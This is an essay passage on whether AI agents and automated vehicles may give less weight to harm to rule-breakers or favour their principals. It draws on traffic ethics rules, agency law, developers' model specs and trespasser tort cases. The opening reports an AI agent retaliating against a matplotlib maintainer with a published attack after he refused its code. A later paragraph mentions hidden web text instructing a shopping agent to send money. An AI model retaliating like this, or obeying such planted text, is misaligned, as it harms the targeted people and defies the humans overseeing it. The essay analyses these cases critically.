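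Shambaugh was applying one of matplotlib's rules. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, which limits the burden on its volunteers. If either Shambaugh or the agent ignored a rule, it was the agent. Shambaugh had also written up this particular task to give beginners practice, and the maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

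The agent may not have acted on its own. Its anonymous operator says they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it went online. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted alone, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. The agent's standing instructions included "Don't stand down" and a directive not to let humans or AI bully it.

In its posts, the agent treated a refusal as an offense, and then treated damage to the supposed offender's reputation as fair, though nothing in either account suggests that it gave harm to Shambaugh a numerical weight. The error also spread to readers. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

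### Who decides what counts as a violation

Someone who gets a ticket can see the evidence and contest it in court, but a pedestrian can't contest the speed that a vehicle's designer chose in advance. This is a good reason to leave penalties to courts, but it doesn't require agents to ignore suspicious behavior. A shop may refuse a card that appears to be stolen, and a vehicle has to predict whether another driver will run a red light. Neither has to decide whether the person is guilty or give less weight to that person's safety.

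The law can also change while the danger stays the same. New York's ban on jaywalking ended over a weekend in October 2024, after the mayor let 30 days pass without signing or vetoing the council's bill, as Marcelo (2024) reported in *Crossing against the light?*. The bill lets pedestrians cross at any point, even against a signal, according to the summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 346* (2024). Suppose a delivery vehicle gave illegal crossers a weight of 0.1. It would have driven past a busy midblock crossing without slowing on the Friday, then slowed down there for the same danger on the Monday.

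A designer could avoid this by discounting harm to careless people instead of lawbreakers, but carelessness is harder for a vehicle to detect than a person's position in the road.

The police had also enforced the old rule unevenly. Of the people who received summonses in 2023, 92% were Black or Latino, according to Streetsblog NYC, although these groups make up about half of the city's population. For the 786 pedestrian-related summonses in the first half of 2024, the share was 77%, according to Michigan Public, citing the news site Gothamist. A deputy police chief, Thomas Alps, defended the department by saying that officers had targeted areas with many pedestrian crashes, Streetsblog NYC (2024) reported. The figures don't show who was crossing illegally, or where, so they can't settle whether he was right. Still, when officers ticket so few of the people who break a rule, a ticket is better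 evidence of where the officers were than of who crosses dangerously.

A defender of the discount can fairly say that police enforce rules selectively, while a discount based only on where someone is standing applies to every illegal crosser alike. Unequal policing is therefore a stronger objection to agents that learn who breaks rules from police or court records, such as a purchasing agent that looks up sellers' past offenses. But even a discount based only on sensor data would most affect people in neighborhoods with few crosswalks, where they have more reason to cross illegally.

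### What German and European rules say

Official rules for automated vehicles mostly favor weighing everyone's safety equally, but they leave some room to consider who is responsible. For unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving strictly prohibits distinctions based on personal features (age, gender, and physical or mental constitution). It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though it accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The listed features don't include breaking a traffic rule.

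The last sentence of Rule 9 forbids those who help to generate "mobility risks" to sacrifice people who are not involved. This seems to protect Sven, the man on the footpath, from a vehicle that swerves to spare the three students. The sentence doesn't give a lower weight to the lives of people who are involved, such as jaywalkers, who arguably help to generate the risk by stepping into traffic.

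The rule also doesn't define who is involved. Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks legislators could decide that only motor vehicles contribute to the risk, or that society as a whole does, because everyone depends on transport. If only motor vehicles contribute, a jaywalker is a non-involved party, and the rule protects him.

The commission's Rule 5 is more relevant to everyday driving. It says vehicles should drive defensively, anticipate danger and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, and it makes no exception for those who break rules. Under Rule 8, a decision between one life and another depends on the specific situation, including "unpredictable" behavior by the people affected, and nobody can program such decisions so that they are beyond ethical question. Rule 8 therefore allows a person's conduct to matter, but it gives little support to a fixed weight.

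Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions, which Hölzer sets out:

- The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it can't avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority.
- If it can't avoid harming one human life or another, it must not weight them further by personal characteristics.

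These conditions leave out the commission's ban on offsetting victims and its sentence about mobility risks. A court might not regard running into the road as a personal characteristic, because it is something a person does. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the law permits it to consider responsibility when a death is unavoidable. That argument would be harder to make about the illegal crossing, because the duty to avoid and reduce harm has no exception for people at fault. A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles similarly bans weighting by personal characteristics. It also requires vehicles to take account of road users' vulnerability, and a pedestrian is equally vulnerable whether or not he is crossing legally.

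In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, an independent expert report for the European Commission, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) declined to prescribe an answer to every dilemma. They thought a vehicle might have difficulty switching from ordinary risk reduction to a special program for dilemmas, and they wanted the public to help decide what it should do. Their approach allows responsibility to count if the public wants it to, as many survey respondents do.

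### Braking as the default

Hölzer bases his case for braking by default partly on a United Nations regulation for systems that keep a car in its lane. The regulation allows swerving only if it is at least as safe as braking for the car's occupants and other road users, does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to slow down unmanageably.

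To meet these conditions, software would have to estimate the danger to people it may not have detected and whose reactions it can't predict. If the car leaves the road, it may also hit obstacles, lose grip or roll over. Hölzer concludes that until software can manage these uncertainties, it should brake. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, but he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate and says the views are his own.

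Braking doesn't require deciding who is at fault, and it gives nobody's life less weight. Rule-breakers would still often be harmed more under Hölzer's default of braking, because the person in front of the car is often the one who stepped out illegally. Hölzer seems to accept this. He expects most such dilemmas to result from unlawful behavior, and he finds it ethically questionable to weigh the lives of law-abiding people against the lives of those who caused the danger.

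The default also does not specify how fast the delivery vehicle should approach the illegal crossing. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it is more than twice as long at 30 miles an hour as at 20. An agent that gave jaywalkers little weight when choosing its speed could brake as soon as it detected one and still kill him.

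## The case for favoring the principal

An agent that gave everyone's interests equal weight would be useless in a negotiation. Suppose a company will pay up to $1,000 for a machine part and the seller will accept as little as $800. The company wants an agent that will bargain for the lower price, but an impartial agent would have no reason to prefer $800 to $1,000, because every dollar off the price is a gain for the company and an equal loss for the seller.

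In *The Lawyer as Friend*, the legal philosopher Charles Fried (1976) compared a lawyer to a friend with a limited purpose. Morality lets people do more for their friends than for strangers, even when the strangers need help more, and Fried argued that a lawyer may favor a client in the same way. Someone who doesn't understand the law can't use their rights without such help. Many people are just as confused when they deal with an insurer or a bank, and an AI agent that took their side could help them a lot.

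Lawyers' partiality has a justification that a delivery vehicle's would lack, though, because nobody in the vehicle argues for the pedestrian. The philosopher David Luban calls this justification the "adversary system excuse": a lawyer may disregard the other side's interests because the other side has a lawyer too, and a judge decides between them. The American Bar Association's model rules also limit lawyers' partiality by forbidding them to help a client commit fraud and allowing them to reveal a client's secrets to prevent a reasonably certain death or serious injury.

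The pedestrian also has a right to reasonable care from drivers, whereas a seller who gets $800 has done badly in a bargain but had no right to $1,000. A company can therefore consistently want an agent that ignores a seller's profits and gives full weight to a pedestrian's safety.

### Would anyone ride in an impartial car?

Loyalty is easier to defend when the principal's own life is at risk. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, 2016) reports surveys of US residents about cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to buy such cars but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. They said they would be less willing to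 buy a self-driving car if the law required it to minimize deaths.

If people act on these preferences, a car that favors its passengers could save lives overall. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people a year in a city if they did all the driving, impartial automated cars would kill 20, and cars that favor their passengers would kill 25. If people trust the impartial cars with 40% of the driving, 68 people die each year, with 60 killed by human drivers and 8 by automated cars. If they trust the passenger-favoring cars with 80% of the driving, 40 people die each year.

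This argument gives every life equal weight. It supports favoring passengers only as a way to get people out of more dangerous cars, so it fails if people would use impartial cars just as much. The surveys asked about rare and dramatic sacrifices, and people's answers may not predict what they will buy. The argument also doesn't apply to the delivery company, whose vehicle carries parcels. Customers might switch to a cheaper service, but they won't avoid one because its vans put people's safety ahead of packages.

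### What agency law means by loyalty

The law has long governed people who act for others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarizes US common law, and courts often consult it. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the agent) agrees to act on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control. The relationship is *fiduciary*, so the agent must put the principal's interests first within it. Section 8.01 requires the agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship.

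The duty of loyalty mainly protects principals from their own agents, so it supports a principal-favoring policy less than it may seem to. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of an agent whom you send to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. He violates this duty if he finds them for $9,000, bills you for $10,000 and keeps the difference. Similarly, an AI agent asked to buy an item under $500 might find one at $425 but buy another at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have paid too little attention to this problem because they usually consider only the agent and its user, not the company behind the agent.

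In both examples, the conflict is between the principal and someone who should be serving the principal. The duty of loyalty determines who should keep the $1,000, but it doesn't require an agent to value a stranger's safety less than the principal's convenience.

Tort law governs what the agent owes the stranger. Under section 7.01 of the Restatement, an agent who harms a third party through tortious conduct is liable even if he was acting with the principal's authority. As Riedl and Desai put it, "The principal's authority never supersedes the law." Suppose a courier's boss tells him to drive at 50 miles an hour through a 30-mile-an-hour zone, and the courier hits someone. The courier is liable for his own negligence, and under section 7.04 the boss is liable too. The courier had no duty to obey, because section 8.09 requires agents to follow only *lawful* instructions.

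So a company can't permit its agent to be careless, because it has no right to be careless itself. This limits how far the agent may favor the company. An agent that multiplies the company's costs by six would skip the $2 precaution even when the pedestrian is crossing lawfully at a crosswalk. Skipping it is negligent under the Hand formula, and the agent's loyalty to the company would not excuse it. Agency law doesn't settle whether this changes when the victim is breaking a rule. That depends on what duties people owe to rule-breakers under tort law.

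### When the agent can't be sued

These rules give a human agent personal reasons to refuse a dangerous order, because the courier may lose his savings or go to prison if he hits someone. He may also care about the people on the street. Software has no savings to lose, and section 7.01 doesn't apply to a driverless van because a comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. The victim has to sue the company that operates the van or the one that built it.

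In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on AI agents, which make decisions very quickly, in great numbers, and in ways that people can't interpret. He gives the example of a user telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, and asks whether there are implicit limits on how it may do so. A human employee would assume that fraud was out of the question. Kolt argues that agency law and economics were developed to solve principals' problems with their agents, and that the governance of AI agents should also be *inclusive*, meaning that it should consider people other than the user.

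Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They treat agency law as a specification, a list of harms for engineers to prevent, rather than as law for courts to apply directly to software. For example, the law penalizes a human agent who exceeds his authority, but engineers can prevent software from exceeding its authority by restricting the interfaces it uses to reach other companies' systems. Desai and Riedl also want developers to add loyalty to the values they train into models.

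An interface can block an unauthorized purchase, but it is much less useful for limiting the van's speed, because the company has authorized the van to drive there. If designers want software to act as a decent courier would, they have to build in his concern for the people on the street as well as his loyalty to his boss. A specification with only the loyalty would omit the part of the law that protects everyone else.

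The law of agency also helps third parties find out whom they are dealing with. Riedl and Desai call the lack of this information the *disclosure problem*. A seller who doesn't know who is behind an agent can't judge whether to do business with that person, and may not know whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong. Scott Shambaugh had this problem when the agent MJ Rathbun attacked him online, because its operator was anonymous. A principal who is hard to identify is hard to sue, and so has less reason to care how the agent treats strangers.

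### What developers ask of their models

Companies that train general-purpose models have to decide how loyal to make them, and they have published some of their answers. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that users and developers can change most of the rules, and that OpenAI keeps firm limits only where needed to protect people.

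Two of the other values also concern third parties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Neither description makes an exception for people at fault, and a dishonest seller is affected when an agent reports him, just as an honest one is.

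OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), however, describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own initiative. A model that follows this approach is more like a loyal employee who works within safety rules than an official who weighs everyone's interests. It helps the buyer get the part for $800 without weighing the seller's profits, but stops at firm limits on serious harm.

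Those limits matter less for harm that is small or unlikely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that OpenAI moved the instruction to control and communicate side effects from the root level, which only OpenAI can change, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. He regrets the change, though he mentions an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference. A $10 risk to a stranger looks more like a side effect than a catastrophe, so how an agent treats it may depend a good deal on what its user wants.

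Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. Its constitution for Claude compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but doesn't violate the safety codes that protect other people. It also lists, among the standards of a conscientious professional, not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. When Claude weighs a possible harm, Anthropic wants it to consider factors such as how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they consented and how vulnerable they are. The list doesn't include whether the victim was breaking a rule. Consent comes closest, but a jaywalker who accepts some risk from traffic has not consented to less careful driving.

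Both companies do address third parties who act in bad faith. Anthropic lets Claude treat other AI agents with suspicion once they show ill intent. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk. For example, someone might hide text in a web page instructing a shopping agent to send money to a stranger. The agent should ignore the text, but it doesn't follow that the agent may wreck the writer's business.

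OpenAI's earlier guidance was more direct about punishment. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to make enforcing laws or morality a goal of their own, and gave vigilantism as an example. An agent that took less care around lawbreakers to punish them would be doing something very similar.

Having no exchange rate between a principal's money and a stranger's safety may not matter much for a chatbot, but an engineer who writes vehicle software has to choose one, or choose a rule that implies one.

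### Letting the passenger choose

Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor (2017) proposed in *The Ethical Knob* that the passenger should use a knob to choose how a self-driving car behaves when it can't avoid harming someone. The altruistic setting favors third parties, the egoistic setting favors the passengers, and the impartial setting between them gives everyone equal importance.

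Suppose a car can stay on course, with a 50% chance of killing a pedestrian, or swerve, with a 30% chance of killing its passenger. The car swerves on the impartial setting, because 30% is less than 50%. If the passenger turns the knob until her life counts double, the risk to her counts as 60%, and the car stays on course.

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor offer a legal reason for the knob. The law often excuses a person who harms someone else to save her own life in an emergency. A programmer who decides in advance that a stranger should die can't easily use that excuse, since his own life isn't in danger. The knob gives the decision to the passenger, whose life is at risk. But she also decides in advance, so it isn't obvious that an excuse meant for people acting in a panic should cover her. Kauppinen thinks the user should by default bear more of the risk, and would not let her choose the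 egoistic setting.

In *Autonomous Cars* (2017), Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller object on practical grounds to letting people choose their own settings. They argue that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose the egoistic setting lowers a passenger's own risk of death by one in a million and raises the combined risk to everyone else by three in a million. Each passenger is safer choosing it, whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses it, each person's risk rises by an average of two in a million, because other people's choices add three and their own removes only one. They conclude that the state should require one setting for all cars, which would be in everyone's interest.

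### Claims, valences and profiles

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Katherine Evans, Nelson de Moura, Stéphane Chauvier and colleagues, 2020) describes Ethical Valence Theory, which covers partiality in more detail. Under this theory, every road user, including the passenger, has a *claim* on the vehicle to be kept safe. The claim's strength depends on how badly the person could be hurt and on their *valence*, a ranking meant to reflect how far society accepts the vehicle protecting that kind of road user ahead of others.

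The vehicle's *moral profile* then determines how it settles conflicts between the passenger's claim and other people's. A vehicle with a profile called risk-averse altruism protects whoever outside the vehicle has the strongest claim, unless that would put its passenger in too much danger. A threshold egoist protects its passenger until the harm to others becomes too severe.

Evans and colleagues offer the theory as a way to build several moral views into a vehicle and find out which ones the public will accept. They don't say which profile is morally correct. A designer could use the theory to discount harm to people who cross illegally by giving them a low valence. That discount would rest on public opinion, which is a weak basis for deciding how much protection someone gets, particularly if the people at risk are unpopular.

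The thresholds are the more attractive part of the design because they can rule out killing a stranger to save a passenger from a bruise, however much the vehicle otherwise favors its passengers. A simple weight would let the agent accept any amount of harm for a large enough benefit.

### Who pays for the passenger's safety

Even a mild preference for passengers shifts risk onto other people. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Brian Berkey (2022), a philosopher at the Wharton School, argues that companies should consider the fair distribution of risk as well as the total number of deaths. Roads will have hybrid traffic, a mix of automated and human-driven vehicles, for a long time. Berkey argues that fairness rules out programming automated vehicles to systematically favor their own occupants over people in other vehicles.

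The objection has force because the benefits of automation are already likely to be uneven. If automated cars are safer and more expensive, the people who ride in them will tend to be richer and will already face less risk. A car that favors them moves some of their remaining risk onto people who couldn't afford one. Pedestrians are even worse off, because they have no vehicle to protect them and create little danger for anyone else.

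One can reply that people can already legally buy safety that puts others in more danger. A heavy SUV, for example, protects its driver partly by doing more damage to the car it hits. But many people think the law is wrong to allow this, and an SUV's weight at least has other uses, while code that counts harm to a passenger double serves only to favor the passenger.

The adoption argument could still justify some favoritism if the favoritism saved enough lives, including those of people who don't own automated cars. In the city described above, deaths fell from 68 to 40. Berkey's objection is strongest when none of the people saved are outside the cars.

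### How two weights compound

As shown earlier, a mild preference for the principal and a mild discount on harm to the rule-breaker can together make the delivery vehicle drive on, because the two weights compound. Let p be the weight on harm to the principal and w the weight on harm to the rule-breaker. The agent protects the principal whenever p times the harm to the principal is greater than w times the harm to the rule-breaker. It will therefore accept up to p/w units of harm to the rule-breaker to spare the principal one unit.

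If the principal's weight p is 2 and a rule-breaker's weight w is 0.2, p/w is 10. A car with these weights would kill nine jaywalkers to save one passenger. The table shows the effect on a $2 precaution.

| Weight on the principal | Weight on a rule-breaker | Harm the $2 precaution must prevent before the agent takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | More than $2 |
| 2 | 1 | More than $4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | More than $10 |
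| 2 | 0.2 | More than $20 |

With both weights, the company would spend at most $1 million to prevent a jaywalker's death, instead of $10 million. Each weight may look moderate to the person who sets it. If a software developer sets the discount and a passenger turns the knob, neither has decided that one passenger is worth ten jaywalkers. If the software also underestimates the chance of hitting someone by half, the ratio doubles to 20 to 1.

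Designers can guard against this by limiting the ratio of the principal's weight to the rule-breaker's weight (p/w) instead of limiting each weight separately. If the ratio can't exceed 2, an agent that counts its principal double has to give rule-breakers full weight.

### Why loyalty doesn't single out rule-breakers

The case for loyalty to the principal doesn't depend on whether anyone else broke a rule. A lawyer defends a client as hard against an honest creditor as against a dishonest one, and a car that protects its passenger does so whether the danger comes from a fallen tree or a jaywalker's mistake. Anyone who wants a loyal agent to take less care around rule-breakers in particular needs a further argument.

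The premise might be that rule-breakers have made themselves liable to harm, as Kauppinen argues about the reckless students. That would give even an agent with no principal a reason to treat them differently, so loyalty to a principal adds nothing to the argument.

Harm to other people might instead matter only when the principal has to pay for it. Suppose courts reduce a careless jaywalker's damages by 90%. The $10 of expected harm at the illegal crossing then costs the company only $1 in expected damages, so an agent that minimizes the company's costs won't spend $2 to prevent that harm. At a lawful crosswalk, expected damages would be the full $10, so the agent would slow down. It would behave as if its designers had set w at 0.1, even though nobody programmed a discount. This is probably the most likely way for a discount to get into real software, since "minimize costs" is such a natural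 instruction. The discount is also hard to defend, since the jaywalker still suffers the other $9 of expected harm.

A better premise is that the rule-breaker is wronging the principal. A seller who ships an empty box is stealing from the company, and someone who steps in front of a robotaxi to trap its passenger is threatening her. A loyal agent has a reason to resist such people that it doesn't have against strangers in general, though that reason could justify only as much harm as it takes to stop them. The premise doesn't cover most jaywalkers, who only delay the delivery company by a few seconds. It fits better when someone climbs the company's warehouse fence at night, because the rule he breaks protects the company's property.

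## What owners owe to trespassers

For a long time, courts in England and the United States let landowners take much less care for the safety of trespassers than for that of customers, and courts in many American states still do. Of all the parts of tort law, this one looks most like giving less weight to harm to people who break rules.

### Invitees, licensees and trespassers

Traditionally, how much care an owner owed people on his land depended on why they were there. The California Supreme Court's *Rowland v. Christian* (1968) defines three categories. An *invitee* comes on business that concerns the owner, like a shopper in a store. A *licensee*, such as a dinner guest, has permission to be there but no business purpose. A *trespasser* enters or stays without any right to. Owners had to take ordinary care to avoid injuring invitees, but their only duty to licensees and trespassers was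 not to injure them willfully or wantonly. "Owner" here includes tenants and anyone else who controls land, because the same rules apply to them.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule to a child in *Addie v Dumbreck* (1929). The facts appear in *Liability for Damage or Injury to Trespassers* (1973), a working paper by the Law Commission, which recommends reforms of English law. A coal company ran a haulage system in a field where it knew young children played, and the hedge was too poor to keep them out. Workers started the machinery without taking precautions, and a wheel killed a four-year-old boy. His father lost the case because the boy was a trespasser. The company would have been liable only if it had meant to harm him or had shown "reckless disregard" of his presence, meaning it knew he was there and did not care whether he got hurt.

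Looking around the field or shouting a warning would have taken almost no effort, and there was a real chance that a child was near the wheel. Under the Hand formula, starting the machinery without doing either was plainly negligent. But the Lords' rule in effect gave a trespasser's death no weight until the company knew he was there.

The Law Commission thought this severe rule had begun more as a by-product of undeveloped negligence law than as a deliberate policy. Nineteenth-century judges held that an owner accepted some responsibility for people by letting them in, which left out anyone who came without permission.

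Another reason was practical. In *Videan v British Transport Commission* (1963), Lord Justice Pearson said that owners may fell trees or "run express trains at full speed through stations" without regard to the general possibility that a trespasser is nearby, which he considered too remote to count. But that reason can't explain *Addie*, where children were very likely to be on the land.

### Trespassers the owner should expect

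Judges found ways around the rule both before and after *Addie*. One was to pretend that the owner had given permission. In *Cooke v Midland Great Western Railway Company of Ireland* (1909), a House of Lords case, a railway kept an unlocked turntable near a public road, and its employees knew that children came through a worn gap in the fence to play on it. If an owner put up with such trespassing for long enough, courts could treat him as having allowed it, even without evidence that he had consented, which turned the children into licensees. Another exception covered owners who put something on their land that was both dangerous and attractive to children, because that was much like inviting them to meddle with it.

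According to the Law Commission, 309 of the 721 trespassers killed or injured on British railway property from 1968 to 1971 were children.

American law stated its exceptions more openly. Owners generally owed trespassers no duty of reasonable care, but Henderson (2009) lists three exceptions in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965): people who constantly intrude, people the owner knows are there, and children.

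In *Humphrey v. Glenn* (2005), Eric Humphrey drove his four-wheeler into an unmarked cable that the Glenns, who leased a farm, had strung across their private road to keep out trespassing vehicles. The jury awarded Humphrey $100,000 but put half the fault on him, according to Ott Law's *Eric Humphrey, Respondent v. Charles Glenn and Dale Glenn*. A finding like that reduces what a victim receives. The Supreme Court of Missouri adopted the exception for constant trespassers, which requires owners to take reasonable care to warn them of certain dangers the owners have created, but it reversed the judgment and sent the case back.

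An owner who discovers a trespasser must warn him of known dangers that ordinary observation would not reveal. George Mason University's *No Duty to Keep Premises Reasonably Safe for Adult Trespassers* describes a case in which this duty didn't help the victim, because the danger came from a sand hill that anyone could see. Under section 336 of the Restatement, the owner must also carry on his activities with reasonable care for a trespasser he knows is there.

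These exceptions depend mostly on what the owner knows and very little on how badly the trespasser behaved. A thief the owner has spotted gets more protection than a lost hiker nobody expected. An agent that gave rule-breakers less weight because of their wrongdoing would protect the thief less than the hiker, so the old law is a poor model for it.

### The retreat from the old rule

*Rowland v. Christian* abolished the three categories in California. James Rowland was a guest in Nancy Christian's apartment when a bathroom faucet handle broke in his hand, severing tendons and a nerve. He said she had known for two weeks that it was cracked and had not told him. The old rules gave a licensee little protection from such defects. The court held that owners must take ordinary care toward everyone, and wrote that a man's "life or limb does not become less worthy of protection" because he has entered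 land without permission.

That is close to the impartial policy, but it doesn't require owners to spend as much on trespassers as on customers. The court accepted that a trespasser is often harder to foresee and that protecting him may cost more. In the Hand formula, those differences belong in P and B, so they aren't a reason to reduce L as well. The court also pointed out that the same precaution often protects everyone. A new faucet handle, for instance, protects a burglar as well as a guest. Rowland was a guest, though, so the court could have decided his case without discussing trespassers.

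English judges were more cautious in the House of Lords case *British Railways Board v. Herrington* (1972). In June 1965, a six-year-old boy was playing in a meadow beside an electrified railway line. The fence had been broken for weeks at least, and in one place its top was about ten inches off the ground. People taking a short cut through the gap had worn a path to it. The boy wandered through and suffered severe burns from the live rail. Seven weeks earlier, a guard had reported children on the line.

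All five judges found for the boy, whose damages came to £7,440, according to the Merton Historical Society's *The Landmark Case of British Railways Board v Herrington*. Lord Reid asked what a "conscientious humane man" with the railway's knowledge, skill and resources would have done. Such a man would weigh the danger and the likelihood of trespassers against the burden of acting, which was small here because the fence would have been easy to mend.

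This sounds a lot like the Hand formula, but the judges agreed that a court could not just ask whether an owner had taken reasonable care, as it would for a lawful visitor. The court first had to find special facts that created a duty. Lord Reid also thought that a poor owner could be required to do less than a large organization, since he had not chosen to deal with trespassers. So after *Herrington*, owners still owed less to trespassers than to lawful visitors, but the judges did not say how much less, and they described the standard in different ways.

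Parliament replaced these rules for England and Wales with the *Occupiers' Liability Act 1984*. Under section 1, an owner has a duty to a trespasser if three conditions hold:

- He knows of the danger or has reasonable grounds to believe it exists.
- He knows, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that the trespasser is near the danger or may come near it.
- In all the circumstances, he may reasonably be expected to offer some protection against the risk.

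If so, the owner must take reasonable care to prevent injury, and a warning is sometimes enough. The third condition still lets a judge expect less of the owner because the victim was trespassing. Under the act, an owner who breaches this duty is also not liable for damage to the trespasser's property. A trespasser who falls through a rotten floor may be able to claim compensation for his broken leg, but not for his broken phone.

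Scotland had required reasonable care toward everyone, including trespassers, since 1960. In a case that the Law Commission describes, a twelve-year-old boy was burned after climbing an electric transformer that the railway had protected with barbed wire. The House of Lords held that the railway was not liable. The case suggests that the duty did not ruin landowners, because an owner who had taken reasonable care could win even when the law gave a trespasser's injuries full weight.

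### Flagrant trespassers

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* comes close to California's position. As the Center for Justice & Democracy's *FAQ* explains, it removes the three categories and requires reasonable care toward everyone except *flagrant* trespassers, people such as burglars who enter in flagrant disregard of the owner's rights. The owner must still not injure them intentionally, willfully or wantonly.

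This rule supports a discount better than the old one did, because the lower duty depends on how serious the wrong is. It does not reduce the protection of a child who crosses a broken fence. But someone has to decide which trespassers are flagrant. Christie (2011), in *A Comment on Restatement Third of Torts' Proposed Treatment of the Liability*, objects that juries and courts would have to make moral judgments with large subjective components, and that different states might draw the line in different places. A vehicle or security robot would have to make these judgments from a few seconds of video, without the witnesses and time to deliberate that a jury has.

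American states still differ on what owners owe trespassers. Some keep the traditional categories and add exceptions, as Missouri did in *Humphrey*. Others require reasonable care toward all lawful visitors but keep a lower duty toward trespassers. States that follow *Rowland* require reasonable care toward trespassers too. Fievet (2009) argues that the Third Restatement strikes a balance between the states that extend this duty to trespassers and those that don't. Its wording resembles the law of the states that do, but its approach also resembles decisions in the states that don't.

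ALEC, which opposes the change, wrote a model bill for state legislatures, the *Trespasser Responsibility Act*, to keep the traditional lower duty. It argues that owners should control their land, that trespassers should take responsibility for themselves, and that litigation is costly and unpredictable. The concern about litigation is reasonable, especially for a homeowner who can't predict how a jury will judge the safety of his garden steps. But it is a reason to limit lawsuits, and doesn't imply that a trespasser's injury matters less.

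### Spring guns

Even courts that let owners neglect trespassers did not let them shoot trespassers with hidden guns. In early nineteenth-century England, some owners protected their land with spring guns, which fired when someone walked into a wire. Lord Morris recounted several lawsuits over them in *Herrington*. In 1807, a boy who had gone onto someone's premises to cut a stick recovered £120 after a spring gun shot him. But in *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), a man who knew there were guns in a wood lost his case because he had accepted the risk.

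In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), a tulip grower set a spring gun in his walled garden, without posting a warning, after thieves had taken flowers and roots worth £20. The gun injured a young man who had climbed over the wall to fetch a stray peafowl for its owner, and the court awarded him damages. Judge Burrough said that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly." The grower could not lawfully have shot the young man himself, so he could not set a gun to do it.

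Unlike the young man, who was an unusually sympathetic trespasser, Marvin Katko was a thief. Edward and Bertha Briney, the defendants in *Katko v. Briney* (Supreme Court of Iowa, 1971), owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had been breaking into for ten years. They had boarded up the windows and put up "no trespass" signs. In June 1967, they tied a shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it at Bertha's suggestion. A month later, Katko broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the gun fired and he lost much of his lower leg.

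Katko pleaded guilty to stealing property worth less than $20. The court fined him $50 and sentenced him to 60 days in jail, but paroled him from the jail term on condition of good behavior. In his civil case, the jury awarded him $20,000 in actual damages and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the judgment. It did not decide whether punitive damages were proper in such a case, because the Brineys had not raised the question in time.

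The court relied on the first *Restatement of Torts*, which says that a landowner may not do with a mechanical device what he could not do "immediately and in person." Even a warning doesn't give him that right. An owner may use reasonable force to remove a trespasser, but not force likely to kill or seriously injure someone who threatens only property. He may use such force against an intruder who threatens someone's life. Justice Larson dissented, partly because he thought the jury should have had to decide whether the Brineys meant to shoot intruders or only to frighten them.

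### Machines that guard property

Meyerowitz (2019) uses *Katko* in *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* to ask whether an owner may let a robot injure thieves. The security robot he describes is much milder than a shotgun. It patrols, sends alerts, records evidence and is supposed to scare intruders away. A human guard could do all of that, so the device rule still allows many useful machines. A robot could also lock a gate or tell an intruder to leave, but it could not run him over to stop him from stealing a pallet of televisions.

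Better recognition would make a deadly device less likely to kill innocent people, but it wouldn't give the owner a right to kill thieves. A spring gun can't tell people apart. The Iowa court mentioned one that killed a policeman who opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop, and another that killed a boy at a chili stand. An AI agent with cameras might avoid both mistakes. But the Brineys lost their case even though their gun hit an actual burglar.

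The exception for threats to life is also narrower than it seems. It does not apply in an empty warehouse, because there is nobody to defend. Even if an intruder attacks a robot with a crowbar, the robot is only property. If people are inside, the owner's agent could in principle use the force that a guard could lawfully use to save them, but it would need to judge correctly whether an intruder was threatening anyone, and an error could be fatal.

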